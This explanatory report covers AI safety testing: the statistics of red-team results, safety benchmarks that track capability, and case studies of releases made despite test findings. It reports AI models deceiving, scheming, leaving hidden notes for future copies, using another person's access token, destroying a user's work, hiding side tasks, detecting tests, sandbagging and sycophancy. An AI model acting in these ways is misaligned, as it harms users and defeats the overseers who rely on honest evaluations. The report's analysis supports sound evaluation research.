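*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how such testers could publish their findings. The company would have a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for sensitive passages to be removed, but the testers would keep control of the report. The testers could also review what the company had left out of its own model card and report, without revealing the details, how much would have helped an attacker and how much would only have embarrassed the company.

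## What a test result can and cannot prove

Even if a company published everything the checklists require and outsiders reproduced its test results, readers would still have to decide whether those results show that the model is safe to release. Often the results support a narrower conclusion, such as that the model fails less than about once in 170 requests, or that it has become better at answering questions.

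### Six red-team exercises

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six publicly documented red-teaming exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, two by Anthropic on early versions of Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. It also surveys 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

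The red-teaming exercises differed widely. One was meant to find risks to national security, but more often the organisers asked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Two lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and visitors to live events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some experts got a version of the model without its safeguards. Testers who were short of time tended to return to the harms that were easiest to produce, so they may not have tried harder attacks. Readers therefore learn very little when a company reports only that it "red-teamed" a model.

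The testers found problematic behaviour in all six cases, but no organisation decided against releasing the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest this may be because employees have a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders might recommend it but usually can't enforce it. The organisations proposed fixes, often in too little detail for anyone to tell whether they had worked. Developers also did little about the jailbreaks academics reported to them, and most of the weaknesses persisted. A rare exception was an attack that made ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI changed the product and its terms of use, but only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after telling the company.

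Feffer and colleagues warned that offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They still thought the exercises had some use. In all six published cases, the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Companies may also do more in private than they disclose, and six cases can't show how often a red team stops a release. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release came later.

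The warning applies best to a company that treats red-teaming itself as proof of safety. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none. That is true of any test, but a test that finds no failures can still give an upper bound on how often the model fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of requests, and testers send it n independent requests. The chance that they see no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still believable after a clean run, statisticians conventionally look for the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

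(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/520, or 0.58%. The result is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 5,800 failures in a million similar requests.

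By the same rule, a test of 100 questions is too small to show that the medicines assistant's true error rate is within the imaginary limit of 2 in 100. Even if the assistant answered every question correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 3%. The company would need about 150 correct answers in a row to bring that upper bound down to 2%.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

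Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts from two rival hypotheses. Under one, the model fails at an elevated rate h. Under the other, it fails at a lower, acceptable rate a. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean run of n tests would be under each:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − h) / (1 − a)]ⁿ

A reader multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the test provided no evidence, and a ratio near 0 means it provided strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

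In Kaur's example, the higher failure rate, h, is 0.1%, the lower rate, a, is 0.05%, and the model passes 520 tests. A model with the higher rate would pass them all 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second, or 0.77. For someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test, the chance of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 44%, which gives little reason to approve a release.

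The same 520 tests are much more useful for common failures. If the two possible failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and the 50% falls to about 7%. Kaur's figures for how easily a faulty model could pass follow the same pattern. The largest test set Kaur reviewed had 2,100 items.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 tests find nothing | Chance that 2,100 tests find nothing | Tests needed to bring that chance below 5% |
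| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

A few hundred tests can therefore rule out a fault that affects one request in a hundred, such as insults or wrong doses, but not one that affects one in ten thousand. A popular assistant with the rarer fault would still fail 100 times in every million relevant requests. That might be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are usable instructions for a weapon. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is that rare, because nobody has measured those rates well.

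How many tests are enough also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. It should approve the model only once the odds of its being unsafe have fallen to 1 to 100, which requires a likelihood ratio of 0.01. If the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate, that takes 915 clean tests when the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Campos's complaint about missing risk tolerances applies here too, because nobody can work out how many tests are enough until someone has said how much worse an unsafe release would be than a delay.

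Kaur thinks that critics who call safety tests nearly worthless have overreacted, and points out that at a 1% harm rate, a clean run of 520 tests is stronger evidence than a single failure. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 tests, so even one failure would be evidence of a lower rate. At a 0.1% rate, one failure does count against the model and is stronger evidence than a clean run. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of clean tests can disprove.

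### What the calculation assumes

These formulas treat every test as an independent draw, like a coin toss. But test sets often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.58% to roughly 2%.

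Companies seldom publish the figures a reader would need to make this correction. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that on 4 of 328 prompts the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. A reader therefore can't calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

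A clean result also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular test set with 9,089 real questions that people had put to chatbots. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This difference may not be a fault, because the test sets imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers, but researchers have no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test sets with. Published attacks have also succeeded by rephrasing a refused request in the past tense, in another language or as part of a role-play.

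Finally, the calculation assumes that the scoring is correct. Testers usually have another AI model grade the answers. The industry consortium MLCommons says in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) that any margin of error it could give would cover chance variation between samples but not mistakes by its automated grader. The grader's error rate was still above target. If a grader misses half of all harmful answers and flags none in a test of 520, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 1.2%, twice what it would be if the scoring were correct.

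### Getting more from each test

Testers can forecast some rare failures from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. This partly avoids the limit set by the rule of three, but the forecast depends on the trend continuing and on real users asking similar things.

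A skilled red team can also provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team would produce the harm with 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it tries and fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this in the example with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the team would also succeed with 85% of acceptable models, its failure gives a ratio of only 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67. Companies that report only how often attacks succeed don't tell readers how often their team would also succeed with acceptable models.

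A company can check whether its testers are able to find a dangerous ability by giving them a model known to have it, which Kaur calls a positive control. If they can't find the ability there, their failure to find it in a new model means little. CSET similarly suggests testing a version without safeguards alongside the guarded one. According to Kaur, companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed with them. Kaur also warns against counting each message as a separate test, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial.

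All of this is weaker if a model can detect that it is being tested. Researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. A red team might then succeed with the reference model and fail with the new one only because the new one detected the test and behaved well. More prompts would not help much, since detecting the test could make the model behave well on all of them. A clean result is still some evidence, but less than the formula implies, and nobody yet knows how to calculate how much less.

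### Safety scores that track capability

A test can be large, varied and correctly graded and still measure something other than safety. Ren and colleagues checked for this by comparing 26 chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with a general measure of their capability.

The measure combines scores from 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions. The scores form a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and each column is rescaled to the same average and spread. A method called principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is a model's capability score, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the grid.

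For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by capability and by safety, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They adjusted the safety scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
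| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that users wrote | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
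| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. A company that simply trains a larger model would probably score better on these, and could then safety-wash unintentionally by advertising the score.

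Ren and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported results on one part of a bias benchmark, BBQ, as a safety measure. The benchmark's makers had included that part only for contrast, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

How a test is scored can matter as much as what it tests. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, because it also depends on whether the model's answers are right. Another measure, which covers only the gap between confidence and accuracy, correlated at 20.1%.

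A low correlation proves only that a benchmark measures something other than capability, not that it measures safety. WMDP's strongly negative correlation is unsurprising because more capable models know more biology.

A score that follows capability can still matter for safety. If the medicines assistant makes fewer dosing errors because the new model knows more pharmacology, fewer children get a wrong dose. The error rate is what counts in deciding whether to release that assistant, whatever caused it. The correlation matters more when a company claims credit for safety work, or when a funder decides which research to support. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the study, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) accept part of this. They say their analysis covers benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, not diagnostic ones that measure whether a model has reached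 some capability threshold. Most tests for dangerous capabilities are diagnostic, so the study gives little reason to dismiss them.

Another objection, from a commenter on that post, was that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so the two scores could rise together without either causing the other. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. adamk, one of the authors, agreed that the correlations don't show causes and could change with newer models or new safety methods.

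### Later studies of safety benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were usable for the main comparisons. Scores on some safety benchmarks, including several for ethics and privacy, again correlated more strongly with capability than with each other. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models differently, and some pairs of refusal or bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

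In a typical question from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. They don't conclude from weak correlations that benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" can cover several different things.

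Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models they tested.

The benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent completes harmful tasks. But it was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, which helps models that are bad at the task. A company could therefore report an accurate score from whichever benchmark makes its model look best.

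Wang and colleagues also show that such correlations can be unreliable when few models are tested. With seven models, they had found an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Ren and colleagues had 26 models, which is better but still not many. Scores did agree when the tests measured similar behaviour. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm scores correlated at +0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether models give harmful help when jailbroken.

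Some of these problems are widespread. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and calls for better measures of probability and a clearer link between what a test measures and the harm it is meant to represent.

### Comparing test results with real use

Companies could make their results much easier to interpret with little extra work. For each kind of harm, they could report the exact numbers of tests and failures, how many tests were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate, and how the testers did on a positive control. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

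Researchers would have to compare such results with what happens after release to learn whether they can support a release decision. Before launch, a company would publish a 95% upper bound on the failure rate for each kind of harm, and the failure rate at which it would withhold the model. Independent reviewers would later count the failures in a random sample of real conversations. If the tests were sound, the true rates should fall below their bounds at least 95% of the time. If the true rates often exceeded the bounds, the tests were too unlike real use, the grading was poor, or the models had behaved better during testing.

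The reviewers' needs would depend on which of these they suspected. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits and found that estimates of how differently a model treats two groups improved more with extra queries and computing power than with deeper access. But auditors needed to see inside the model to detect a developer passing off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Both experiments used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to large language models.

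This comparison would work only for failures common enough to turn up in a sample. Reviewers couldn't count a catastrophe that might happen once until the harm was done. For those risks a company would need other evidence, such as a red team failing to find a dangerous ability in the new model when it reliably finds that ability in a reference model.

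## Releases that went ahead with known problems

The most direct evidence on whether test findings affect releases comes from cases where testers found a fault that was clear without statistics. Google's staff found that its chatbot Bard gave scuba-diving advice that could kill someone, and Google launched it the same spring. Anthropic learned that an early version of one of its models was unusually deceptive, and retrained the model before release.

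### A scale of outcomes

When testing finds a problem, a company can release the product unchanged, fix it first, delay it, restrict who can use it or how, withhold it, or release it and withdraw it later. Companies sometimes choose the more drastic options. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

Some products belong in two places on this scale. The scale doesn't rank responses from bad to good, because a thorough repair may protect users better than a month's delay in which nobody repairs anything. It also doesn't record why a company acted as it did. A company that limits a release to a few thousand users may be worried about harm or short of computers, and companies rarely publish what they had planned before the problem was found.

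### Faults the companies published themselves

In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that judges how well a caption fits an image. In its *Model Card* for CLIP, OpenAI ruled out every deployed use for the time being, commercial or not, and ruled out surveillance and facial recognition permanently. OpenAI had tested CLIP by having it sort photographs of people into categories that included crimes and non-human animals. The results differed significantly by race and gender, and the differences shifted when the testers changed the categories. A developer who chose new categories could therefore introduce a new bias, and OpenAI concluded that untested deployment could be harmful for any purpose.

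OpenAI still let anyone download CLIP, and it had no way to make developers follow the model card. Hugging Face counts about 6.4 million downloads of one version in a single month. That number doesn't measure breaches, because OpenAI intended the model for research and one program can download it many times. Stability AI built the text-reading half of CLIP into Stable Diffusion, the image generator it released to the public in 2022. The bias OpenAI measured may matter less in an image generator, because reading a prompt is very different from labelling a face. But OpenAI made no exception for such uses when it wrote that anyone deploying a model like CLIP would first need to study it carefully in their own setting.

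OpenAI kept much more control over DALL·E 2, which people could use only through its own service. When the preview began in April 2022, the company published a system card titled "Risks and Limitations". In it, OpenAI reported that the model tended to draw stereotypes, such as white men for "lawyer" and women for "nurse". The company first gave access to a limited number of trusted users, added more as it gained confidence in its safeguards, and opened a beta in July.

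During the preview, OpenAI added a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In its own evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That multiple alone doesn't show how often users said so after the change, since a rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold. OpenAI made the change in the system around the model, so another company building on the same model might have needed its own fix.

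In the same document, OpenAI acknowledged the risk that showing off the technology would lead others to invest more in it. The company could have avoided this only by keeping DALL·E 2 secret, but it went ahead with the release.

OpenAI still released DALL·E 2 more carefully than GPT-3, its earlier language model. According to a Vox article in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI knew that GPT-3 was biased but let vetted developers and companies use it commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on OpenAI's policy team, told Vox that the company had so far allowed commercial use and tested for bias in parallel, and that maybe this should change for future models. The reporter saw the DALL·E 2 preview as a step in that direction. A finding that comes too late for one release can apparently affect the next, which people will miss if they judge each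 release separately.

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to the published findings, this version strategically deceived people more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some tests it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

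Anthropic published the advice in its system card when it released a later version in May 2025. Its own staff had seen much the same behaviour and attributed most of it to the model obeying harmful system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. An early version, prompted to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, had looked for a seller of weapons-grade nuclear material.

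The staff then discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning data that contained harmful system prompts. They didn't think this was the whole explanation, and also changed the training in several other ways. Early versions had complied almost every time a system prompt told them to help sell sham medical products. The final model complied about as rarely as previous Claude models.

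Testers found a serious fault and Anthropic repaired it before customers got the model, which is how testing is supposed to work. However, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It used its own similar scenarios to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. Anthropic may well have been right, especially since Apollo's scenarios were artificial and most of them told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". But Apollo's advice covered only the early version, so readers can't tell what Apollo would have advised about the final one.

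### Claude Opus 4.6

Nine months later, outside testers had little time to examine Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives the release date as 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's output so often included remarks that it might be in a test that Apollo expected to learn little without long further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. According to a summary that Apollo helped to write and endorsed, the testing counts as evidence neither for nor against the model, so this was not an objection to release like the one Apollo made over Opus 4.

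The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model for three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. It cautioned that the model might behave differently outside a test. Given one real conversation and one from a test, the model picked out the test 80% of the time.

Anthropic's staff had found other problems during months of using and testing the model. In one case, it needed to log in to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found an access token that it had identified as somebody else's and used it without asking. In another, it destroyed a user's unsaved work on a coding project. During a small trial with office software, an automated tester got it to write instructions for making mustard gas in a spreadsheet. The model had also become better at carrying out a suspicious side task without attracting attention when a tester told it to.

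Anthropic reported all this and wrote that none of the increases in bad behaviour "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment". Few companies have stated the link between findings and a decision so directly. A defender could argue that the faults were mild and Anthropic was right to go ahead, while a critic could reply that the launch was never in doubt. Readers can't judge between these views without knowing how serious a fault had to be to affect the assessment.

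The release of Opus 4.6 also showed signs of haste. Anthropic acknowledged that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company thought the risk was small, but warned that teams might come to accept code they didn't fully understand. On 10 February, five days after the launch, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that the release was correct but that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision about a future model.

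One change in the release of Opus 4.6 does match an earlier finding. After Anthropic repaired Opus 4, the remaining harmful behaviour usually required both a harmful system prompt and a "prefill", in which a developer writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets it continue. Anthropic stopped developers from prefilling answers in Opus 4.6, although they could still invent whole earlier turns of a conversation. It described the removal as part of a change to its programming interface, so safety may not have been the only reason.

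### Warnings from inside Microsoft

The companies chose to publish the findings above. Journalists uncovered others by talking to staff, who usually wanted more caution than they got.

In 2022 Microsoft's ethics and society team tested Bing Image Creator, a tool that uses DALL·E. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team wrote in a memo that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", produced images almost impossible to distinguish from the artist's own work. The team warned of harm to artists' livelihoods and to Microsoft's brand, perhaps mentioning the brand because they expected executives to listen to that argument. They proposed blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace where someone who searched for an artist could buy that artist's work.

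Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries in October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made some smaller change, but outsiders can't tell whether that change fixed the problem without knowing what it was.

The same month, Microsoft cut the team, which had roughly 30 people at its largest in 2020, to about seven. A vice president, John Montgomery, told the team that the pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was very high. Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said its overall investment in such work was growing.

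Copilot Designer was already on the market when Shane Jones, a senior Microsoft engineer, raised concerns about it. The product generated images with OpenAI's DALL·E 3, and Jones found that it sometimes produced harmful content in response to harmless prompts. For the prompt "car accident", some of its images included a sexually objectified woman. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Microsoft advised Jones to tell OpenAI, and he did. In December 2023 he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which he says he deleted because Microsoft's lawyers demanded it. He then took his concerns to US Senate staff and, in March 2024, to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board.

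In his letter to the commission, quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, Jones wrote that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to take the product off the market until it had better safeguards, and that the company had refused. Microsoft said it appreciated his testing and had recommended its internal reporting channels.

After his letter became public, The Decoder (2024) reported that the tool was blocking several of the prompts that had produced troubling pictures, such as "pro choice" and "four twenty", and refusing to draw children with assault rifles. It still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Microsoft said only that it constantly adjusted its filters. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the changes after three months of complaints had not, though Microsoft may already have been working on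 them.

Jones also noticed that ChatGPT wouldn't produce the same harmful images, because OpenAI and Microsoft put different safeguards on the same model. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card lists ChatGPT's refusals among the protections. The card could therefore be accurate about OpenAI's product but a poor guide to Microsoft's.

### Bard, and the chatbot Google held back

Before Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, it asked employees to try it. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that besides the diving advice, Bard gave instructions for landing a plane that would have led to a crash. In February one employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were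 contradictory or badly wrong.

In March, two members of Google's Responsible Innovation group, which reviewed products against the company's AI principles, submitted a risk evaluation and recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process said the group's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

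Gennai disputes this. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the analysis and added more risks to it, and that reviewers weren't supposed to say whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment. She passed the analysis to senior leaders, who she said approved a limited launch with disclaimers and stronger safeguards. Even on her account, the people who assessed the risks had no say in the decision, and their recommendation would not have reached the people who made it.

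Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and restricted how much they could interact with it, according to Fortune (2023). It told the Times that it had made the launch a limited experiment because of the internal debates. If so, the objections had some effect, though less than the reviewers wanted. The restrictions would also have suited a company worried about its reputation, and Fortune pointed out that a misbehaving chatbot could threaten Google's advertising business. The Hindu reports that Google dropped one of the restrictions, the waiting list, soon after its conference on 10 May, about seven weeks after the launch.

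Google had been more cautious in 2020, when it announced a similar chatbot, Meena, but judged it too risky to release, according to three people who knew about the process. Digital Trends reports that two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to publicly demonstrate their conversational AI, but that executives refused because it fell short of company safety and fairness standards.

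Between Meena and Bard, OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told its advanced technology review council that releasing AI was now the company's priority. In December 2022 Gennai told her group that a score of 80% or 85% on Google's fairness measure, rather than 99%, might be enough to launch a product. Google was prepared to lower this standard once a competitor was ahead, though it still required 100% on child safety. Bard may have been a safer product than Meena, and some employees thought it safer than rival chatbots. Still, it is very unlikely that Google would have launched Bard in March 2023 if ChatGPT had not existed.

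### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI took back

OpenAI gave the fullest account of a release decision, after the release had gone wrong. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a sycophantic model update. The update had done well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's launch process didn't test for it. Managers gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' vague concerns and released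 the update. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the update had made the model too sycophantic. Staff changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI thinks one cause of the problem was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The trial before launch also measured whether users liked the model, so a model trained to please them was likely to pass despite this fault. The expert testers were a more independent check, but they couldn't quantify what they found.

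The post also shows that the tests that could stop a launch at OpenAI were mostly tests of direct harm by malicious users. The company had used its tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) more to track progress than to block releases. It promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch in future, even when the evidence was only qualitative. A system card may therefore list both kinds of results side by side, although only one kind could have stopped the release.

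OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards only for big launches. It expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. If the update had been only mildly annoying, users would not have learned about the testers' unease from OpenAI's documents.

### The cases together

| Case | Finding | When the public learned of it | Outcome | Company's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
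| CLIP, 2021 | Racial and gender bias when labelling people | In the model card | Unchanged, with deployed uses excluded only on paper | Deployers must first study the model in their own setting |
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | Stereotyped images of people | At the start of the preview | Restricted, then partly fixed | Gradual release let it learn and improve |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Early version schemed and obeyed harmful system prompts | At release | Fixed first | The final model behaves much like others on the market |
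| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Reckless actions and better concealment of side tasks | At release | Mostly unchanged | No finding was serious enough to affect the assessment |
| Bing Image Creator, 2022 | Close copies of living artists' styles | About five months after launch, through the press | Disputed: unchanged or partly fixed | It modified the tool before launch |
| Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Harmful images from harmless prompts | After launch, from Jones | Unchanged, then partly fixed after publicity | It constantly adjusts its filters |
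| Meena, 2020 | Too risky by Google's own standards | Later, through the press | Withheld | It fell short on safety and fairness |
| Bard, 2023 | Dangerous and false answers | Weeks after launch, through the press | Restricted for some weeks | It launched a limited experiment because of the debates |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Behaviour that felt slightly off to testers | A week after launch, from OpenAI | Unchanged, then withdrawn | Launching was the wrong call |

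Apollo, Bard's reviewers and Jones made the strongest recommendations, each urging a company to keep a product away from users. Only Apollo's advice was followed by a clear fix. That may be because Apollo examined an early version, when Anthropic could still retrain the model, while Bard's reviewers reported in the month of the launch and Jones complained about a product already on sale. It may also have helped that Anthropic's staff had found the same fault. Late objections are harder to act on, so a company that wants its testers to have any influence has to bring them in early.

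The companies were also more willing to adjust a product than to keep it off the market. OpenAI made the pictures more diverse, Anthropic retrained its model and Microsoft blocked some prompts. Meena is the only product in the table that a company held back, and Google had no competing chatbot to worry about at the time.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

The leaked cases are not a fair sample, so counting the rows can't show what share of warnings companies ignore. Employees whose warnings led to no change have more reason to talk to a journalist than those whose warnings led to a repair. Reporters also have little interest in a bug that was fixed before launch, but they will look for sources if a product later embarrasses the company.

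News coverage can greatly exaggerate how often a company ignores safety warnings, as a made-up example shows. Suppose staff raise 100 serious warnings, and the company acts on 80 and ignores 20. Employees leak 5 of the ignored warnings to the press, which also reports 1 of the 80 repairs. A newspaper reader would know of 6 warnings, 5 of them ignored, and might think the company ignores 83% of serious warnings, when it actually ignores 20%.

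System cards can distort the picture in the other direction. If the same company writes about 20 of its repairs and only 1 of the warnings it ignored, someone who reads only system cards will think it acts on 95% of its warnings. This may be part of why company staff and outside critics, who mostly see different cases, disagree so much about whether testing matters.

Some warnings appear in neither source. Google employees who work on ethics told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile, and people who believe that will probably raise fewer concerns. A company could then have a low rate of ignored warnings because its staff had given up. Products that a company quietly dropped are missing too. People learned why Google had held back Meena largely because reporters wanted to know how it had fallen behind OpenAI.

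If Anthropic's account is accurate, Claude Opus 4 disproves the claim that findings never change a model before release. OpenAI says it launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, which shows that a company can hear such doubts and launch anyway. These cases may not be representative, so we can't use them to judge how often either thing happens.

### A record of findings and decisions

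To find out what is normal, someone would need a record linking each finding to what the company did next. For the medicines assistant, an entry might show that on 4 May the red team found 6 wrong children's doses in 100 questions and recommended delaying the launch planned for 20 May. It would include the name of the manager who decided on 10 May to launch on schedule with a warning label, and the manager's reasons. It would also show which version the red team tested, which version customers received, and how many errors remained when the team repeated the test.

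An independent investigator could draw a random sample of such entries from several companies, including entries for products that were never released. If findings influence decisions, serious ones should lead to more repairs, delays and cancellations than mild ones. If launch dates and products changed about equally often whatever the testers found, that would be strong evidence that the findings had little influence. The investigator could also compare quiet periods with the weeks after a rival's launch, to see whether similar findings had less effect when the company was in a hurry.

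Staff would have to record and date each finding before the decision and keep the original wording. Otherwise a company could write its reasons afterwards or keep only an edited evaluation, which is what Google's reviewers and Gennai disagreed about. Reviewers would also need permission to say whether they think the product should launch. If they may only list risks, nobody can later check whether managers followed their advice.

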